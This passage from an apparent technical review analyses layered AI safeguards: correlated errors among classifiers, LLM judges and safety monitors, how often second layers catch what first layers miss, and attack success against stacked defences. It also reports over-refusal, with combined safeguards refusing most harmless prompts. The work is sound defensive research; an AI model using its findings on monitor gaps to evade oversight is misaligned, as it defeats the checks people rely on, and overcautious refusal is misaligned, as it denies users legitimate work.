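Attacks are a faster way to look for mutual errors, but they miss many. In 108,000 checks, the verifier found 49,978 mutual errors and the best of three attacks only 27,703. The attacks also made the two MNIST ensembles look more alike. Across all six radii, their average uniqueness scores were 83% and 93% when measured with the best attack, but 55% and 77% with the verifier.

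The verifier's advantage may be hard to keep for larger networks. Checking pairs was much easier than checking whole ensembles. On MNIST, about 1% of the pair checks timed out after two hours, compared with 35% of the checks on all five networks after 24 hours. But these networks have only about 24,000 weights each, while a CNN7 network in CTBENCH has more than 10 million parameters. Certified training makes networks easier to verify, which might partly make up for the difference in size.

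### Pairing a robust network with a standard one

The ensembles so far consist of similar networks. A robust network and a standard one have more obviously different weaknesses, since the standard CNN7 network is right on most of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images that MTL-IBP gets wrong. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine the two by averaging their class probabilities:

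(1 − α) × standard network's probability + α × robust network's probability

The robust network's weight α is at least one half, so that its prediction can prevail when the two networks disagree. Bai and colleagues average probabilities instead of raw class scores, which have no upper limit. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the standard network can do only limited harm when an attack fools it.

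The mixture keeps part of the robust network's guarantee. In the worst case, an attack makes the standard network assign probability 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the correct one. The mixture is still correct if the robust network's lead for the correct class is greater than (1 − α)/α. The certificate must therefore prove that the robust network keeps a lead of this size everywhere within the perturbation radius, whereas an ordinary certificate only requires a positive lead. The required lead is 0.25 when α = 0.8 and 1 when α = 0.5, where the robust network would have to be completely certain.

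If the robust network's class probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of L and its lead at the original image is m, the mixture's certified radius is

(m − (1 − α)/α)/(2L)

For m = 0.6 and α = 0.8, this is 58% of the robust network's own radius. Bai and colleagues show that the required lead cannot be smaller without further assumptions about the standard network.

Wherever this guarantee holds, the mixture gives the same answer as the robust network. The standard network can correct a mistake only where the robust network's lead is small, and the mixture has no certificate there. The mixture can therefore raise natural accuracy, but it certifies only images that the robust network already certifies on its own.

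Natural accuracy improves because robust networks tend to be much less confident when they are wrong. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a range of published robust models, on both unaltered and attacked images. The standard network can therefore often overrule the robust network's mistakes on unaltered images, while the robust network's correct answers on attacked images usually outweigh the standard network's mistakes.

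MixedNUTS strengthens this effect without retraining either network. It first replaces the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. The robust network then overrules that choice only if its own top class leads the standard network's by more than (1 − α)/α. MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's scores to shrink small leads and enlarge large ones. A search sets the transformation's three parameters so that the standard network corrects as many mistakes as possible. On CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, the search also requires the robust network to keep a large enough lead on 98.5% of the attacked images it classifies correctly.

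On CIFAR-100, mixing a standard network with a robust one raised natural accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.87 points, compared with the robust network alone. Errors on unaltered images fell by 29% on CIFAR-10, 32% on CIFAR-100 and 12% on ImageNet, while errors under attack rose by 4.7%, 1.5% and 2.6%. The extra computation was as little as 25% of what a leading robust network needs. The gains came from differences in the networks' errors, since the standard network was right on images that the robust one got wrong. Bai and colleagues tested the mixture with attacks adapted to it, not with certificates, so the true adversarial accuracy could be lower.

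The search that sets the transformation assumes that the standard network correctly classifies every unaltered image that the robust network does. Earlier comparisons of standard and robust networks did not confirm this nesting of errors. If it is only partly true, the standard network will sometimes overrule a correct answer from the robust one. The measured accuracies already include any such losses, so the reported gains don't depend on perfect nesting.

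## What measurements of layered safeguards show

A designer who adds a second safeguard needs to know how often it misses the inputs that the first one has already missed. This conditional miss rate can be far higher than the second safeguard's miss rate on all inputs. If the first safeguard misses a share p₁ of inputs, it is

P(second misses | first misses) = P(both miss) / p₁

The CNN5 and CNN7 networks trained with IBP often fail on the same MNIST test images. CNN7 fails on 6.2% of all the test images, but on 68% of those that CNN5 fails on (526 of 771). If their failures were independent, CNN7 would certify about 94% of the images that CNN5 fails on, but it certifies only 32%.

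When two safeguards have the same miss rate p, and the correlation between their misses is φ, the second misses a share φ + (1 − φ)p of the inputs that the first misses. If φ is 0.5, cutting both miss rates from 10% to 1% lowers this share only from 55% to 50.5%, although fewer inputs get past both safeguards.

The safeguards around language models are filters, classifiers and trained refusals, none of which carry certificates. People have tested them on a sample of requests, and the measured miss rates apply only to similar requests. The same arithmetic applies to these safeguards, but it cannot use values of φ measured on certified image classifiers.

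### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Many of these safeguards are language models, so it matters whether models from different developers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

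Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average accuracy agreed about 5 points more often than two average models on the larger leaderboard, and 13.5 points more often on the smaller one. A shared developer added only 2.2 points on the smaller leaderboard. Better models may therefore be less independent as checkers, even if they come from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given.

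Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Questions also vary in difficulty. To try to account for this, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the tested model's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

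That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the difficulty scores came from the same models' answers. If every model in the sample fails on the same questions, the method records those questions as hard and finds no remaining correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests trained to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but adding other kinds of model to the sample revealed the correlation between the forests. They also proved that a sufficiently detailed account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

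The conditional miss rate is the same whichever explanation is right. A designer needs to know the cause only when trying to lower it.

### What a panel of models gains

A common check is to ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

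Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but their figures show some benefit. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and almost 10 points above the models' average accuracy of 74.6%. This is still well below the more than 98% that a majority vote of 15 models with that average accuracy would reach if their errors were independent.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is poor evidence that a better way of combining the models could recover the missing answers. Each question has four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues, however, take the 98.4% figure as a sign that the models collectively know the answers.

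Some of the shared errors came from the test itself. All 15 models missed five questions, including one about a document they had not been given. Such questions make models look more alike than they are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the loss more directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two judges was 0.39. By the formula for the variance of a vote, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average φ could not raise that number above 2.6.

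The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

On the main dataset, Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent votes would have achieved, or 14% with a finer measure. This seems to contradict Jo and colleagues, but they measured difficulty by the models' own results, while Kohli measured it by disagreement among people. Items that people find easy can still be hard for most models. For example, Kohli's model judges tended to see contradictions where people saw none.

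Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that pairwise correlations such as φ do not determine how often three or more models are all wrong, in which case no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. All 17 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. A standard estimate based on pairwise correlations underestimated this share by a factor of about 2.5. A designer with three or more layers should therefore count the inputs that get past all of them.

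### Error rates and correlation

Developers often combine models from different families to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this approach in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open-weight models and five datasets. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, then split this rate into the part expected if the models erred independently and the excess due to correlation.

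Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation (φ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading the models' judgments, φ fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so reducing it modestly had little effect. Individual pairs differed far more, with shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring candidate pairs is therefore much more useful than choosing them by family.

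Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Using probes lowered the rate of shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, mainly because each probe was wrong less often. The rate expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the excess due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also found no clear benefit from mixing families.

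In this 2026 study, 15 small models made rough numerical estimates and tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%, which suggests that the pattern does not come mainly from mistakes in the answer key. Such mistakes could produce it because good models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

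Measuring shared errors usually requires knowing the right answers, which a designer may not have. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this by presenting models with two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. The method gives only a minimum, because it cannot distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two that are right. For written answers, with a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, it detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

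### What the second layer catches

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured safeguards on AI agents, which can do damage directly by deleting a database or publishing a password. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 560 actions that they should block.

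| First layer | Second layer | Second layer misses, all actions | Second layer misses, after the first has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Language model | 10.5% | about 9% |
| Language model | Another language model | 10.5% | about 49% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently. They had 7 missed actions in common, when about 8 would be expected if their failures were independent. The two judges had 29 in common, compared with about 6 expected on the same assumption.

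A layer's standalone accuracy did not predict how much it added. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as missed, but they caught nothing that got past any group of three judges. By the same count, three of the four possible groups of three judges let through 19 to 25 harmful actions. The original rules stopped 17 to 22 of these, and a fourth judge stopped at most 6.

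This supports adding a different kind of safeguard before adding another judge, at least for actions like those tested. However, developers had tuned the rules on some of the test actions. On an outside set, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions, and the overlap between their failures and the judges' was about midway between what independent failures would produce and complete overlap. The tests also involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, and Yang notes that an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them all.

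The first layer is often the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, in which case a monitor adds protection only on requests the model would answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests in several wordings. The model answered 340 of the requests in the wording it answered most often. The four monitors that read the text missed 37% to 74% of the requests the model refused, but 45% to 96% of those it answered. The three that read the model's internal activations missed about a third of the refused requests and more than three-quarters of the answered ones.

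A second monitor helped less than it first appeared to. On 344 requests that the model refused in one wording but answered in another, the best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1% for the single monitor. When Karne set the single monitor to flag 1.8% as well, it missed 116, so the second monitor accounted for only 8 of the 45 extra catches.

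With total false alarms held at 1%, none of the 21 pairs of monitors beat the best single monitor when either monitor could block a request. One pair beat it when the two monitors' scores were averaged instead. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests, more than the best one alone, because each had to use a stricter threshold to keep the total at 1%. Improving one monitor was more effective than combining several. When Karne trained a monitor on varied wordings of the same requests, the share of answered requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%.

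### Seven safeguards under attack

Attackers look for whatever the safeguards have in common, so their requests may get past several layers more often than ordinary ones do. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this for seven safeguards around a small language model from 2023. The safeguards included two text filters, two probes, a guard model trained to recognise harmful content, and an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse. The seventh had the model answer several altered copies of each prompt and took a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed used attacks adapted to each safeguard and argue that researchers have confused three quantities:

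- **Shared weakness by topic.** Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- **Shared failure on one input.** Does the same prompt get past both safeguards?
- **Failure of the assembled system.** How often does an attack on all the layers together succeed?

Two safeguards can be weak on the same topics without ever failing on the same input. This happens if an attacker can get a request past either safeguard, but only with prompts that the other one blocks. Calculating the conditional miss rate, which is how often one safeguard misses an input that the other has missed, therefore requires counting failures on the same inputs. Only measurements of the finished system describe what its users face.

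As a baseline for the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack on the model with no safeguards and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded each time. The average φ between repetitions was 0.62. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, much less than the uncertainty in the measurements. The study therefore does not show that the overlap comes from anything the safeguards have in common.

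Much of this correlation arose because the model complies with some requests far more often than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without safeguards reduced the average φ among these 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On a second model, which refused more often, the drop was only 34%. The share of the correlation due to differences between requests therefore depends on the model as well as the safeguards.

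Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less. The guard blocked nearly everything, which left too few failures to correlate, so the low φ is not evidence of useful diversity. Another kind of attack got past the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first kind, despite using far fewer attempts.

The second quantity, shared failure on one input, mainly showed which safeguards had any effect. Four of the seven left the model's response unchanged on nearly all of 800 attack prompts. Two of these blocked no prompts, so φ between them was exactly 1. Comparing each safeguard with the unprotected model reveals this problem and the one Karne found. On the second model, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but made almost no difference to the outcome, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway.

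For the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the assembled system with an estimate based on testing each safeguard separately.

| Safeguards | Measure | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, without the guard model | Attacks that succeed | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | Attacks that succeed | 2% | 2% |
| All seven | Harmless prompts refused | 60% | 83% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the differences to interactions between the safeguards, but for attacks, chance could explain much of the gap. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests. With a correlation (φ) of 0.62 between repetitions, two attempts would both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the requests that succeed in every separate test therefore lowers the estimate by about 7 points for two tests, even if the safeguards do nothing. The gaps for the four pairs Alotaibi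 and Ahmed assembled were similar, at 7 to 9 points.

In either case, the separate tests made the system look safer than it was. None of the four assembled pairs did better than its stronger member, but all six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best one alone.

### False refusals

Chance is a much less likely explanation for the false refusals, which were the same in all three repetitions. Of 100 harmless prompts, the model refused 8 without safeguards, 39 with the worst single safeguard, and 83 in the assembled system. Those 83 included 23 that no safeguard had caused the model to refuse when tested alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model responds, which can affect later layers. On another 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models often refuse such requests by mistake, the assembled system refused 398.

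Even without interactions, false alarms build up when any layer can block an input. If safeguard i wrongly blocks a share aᵢ of harmless inputs and these errors are independent, k safeguards together wrongly block

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ)

Ten safeguards with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would together block 9.6% of harmless inputs if their errors were independent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the limits when errors are not independent. The combined rate is at least the largest individual rate and at most the sum of the individual rates, so here it lies between 1% and 10%. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, a designer would have to set each safeguard's rate to 0.1%, and each would then miss more harmful inputs.

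Correlated errors therefore make the system less safe when layers miss the same harmful inputs, but easier to use when they wrongly block the same harmless ones.

### Blocking or voting

Correlated layers can still be worth having. A second layer that catches anything the first missed lowers the overall miss rate by p₁ × (1 − conditional miss rate), where p₁ is the first layer's miss rate. Yang's second judge caught about half of the actions that the first had missed, which cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 1.1%, but halving the misses may well justify adding another judge. This calculation assumes that adding a layer does not change how the others behave.

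The choice between letting any layer block an input and requiring a majority depends on how bad misses are relative to false alarms. The next table shows a made-up example with three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of harmful inputs and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. In the correlated case, the safeguards share a single decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, which gives a φ of 0.5 for both kinds of error.

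| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, φ = 0.5 | False alarms, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Any of three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

Blocking whenever any one safeguard raises a flag gives far fewer misses than voting if the safeguards' errors are independent. Most of that advantage disappears when errors are correlated, but this rule still causes more than three times as many false alarms as voting. That makes voting attractive for similar safeguards, such as several language-model judges.

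Majority voting works badly for specialised safeguards because the others can outvote the only one that recognises a threat. Yang tested a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions, so its vote on those actions would usually have been wrong. But when the list could block an action by itself, it stopped two or three harmful actions that had got past each group of three judges, counting referrals to a human as misses.

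### From a principle to a test

Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its approach to safety. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also states the principle, but stating it does not specify how independent the layers must be. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite practical advice from 2025 to stack defences because their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. They found that researchers usually infer this lack of correlation from how different the mechanisms look. Even the partly independent layers that *Towards Safe World Models* recommends would not guarantee a low conditional miss rate.

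The measurements support requiring developers to report how often each layer misses harmful inputs that get past the earlier ones, along with the full system's miss and false-refusal rates. Developers would also have to name the attacks they used, since the same guard model let through 3% of one kind and 19% of another.

Measurements of layered safeguards need a clear definition of a miss. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human instead of blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals counted as caught or missed. The right choice depends on whether someone is available to review them.

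Developers would also need to repeat the tests when a model changes, which can happen without their knowledge. Yang requested a particular model as one of the judges, but the provider supplied an older version for 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response.
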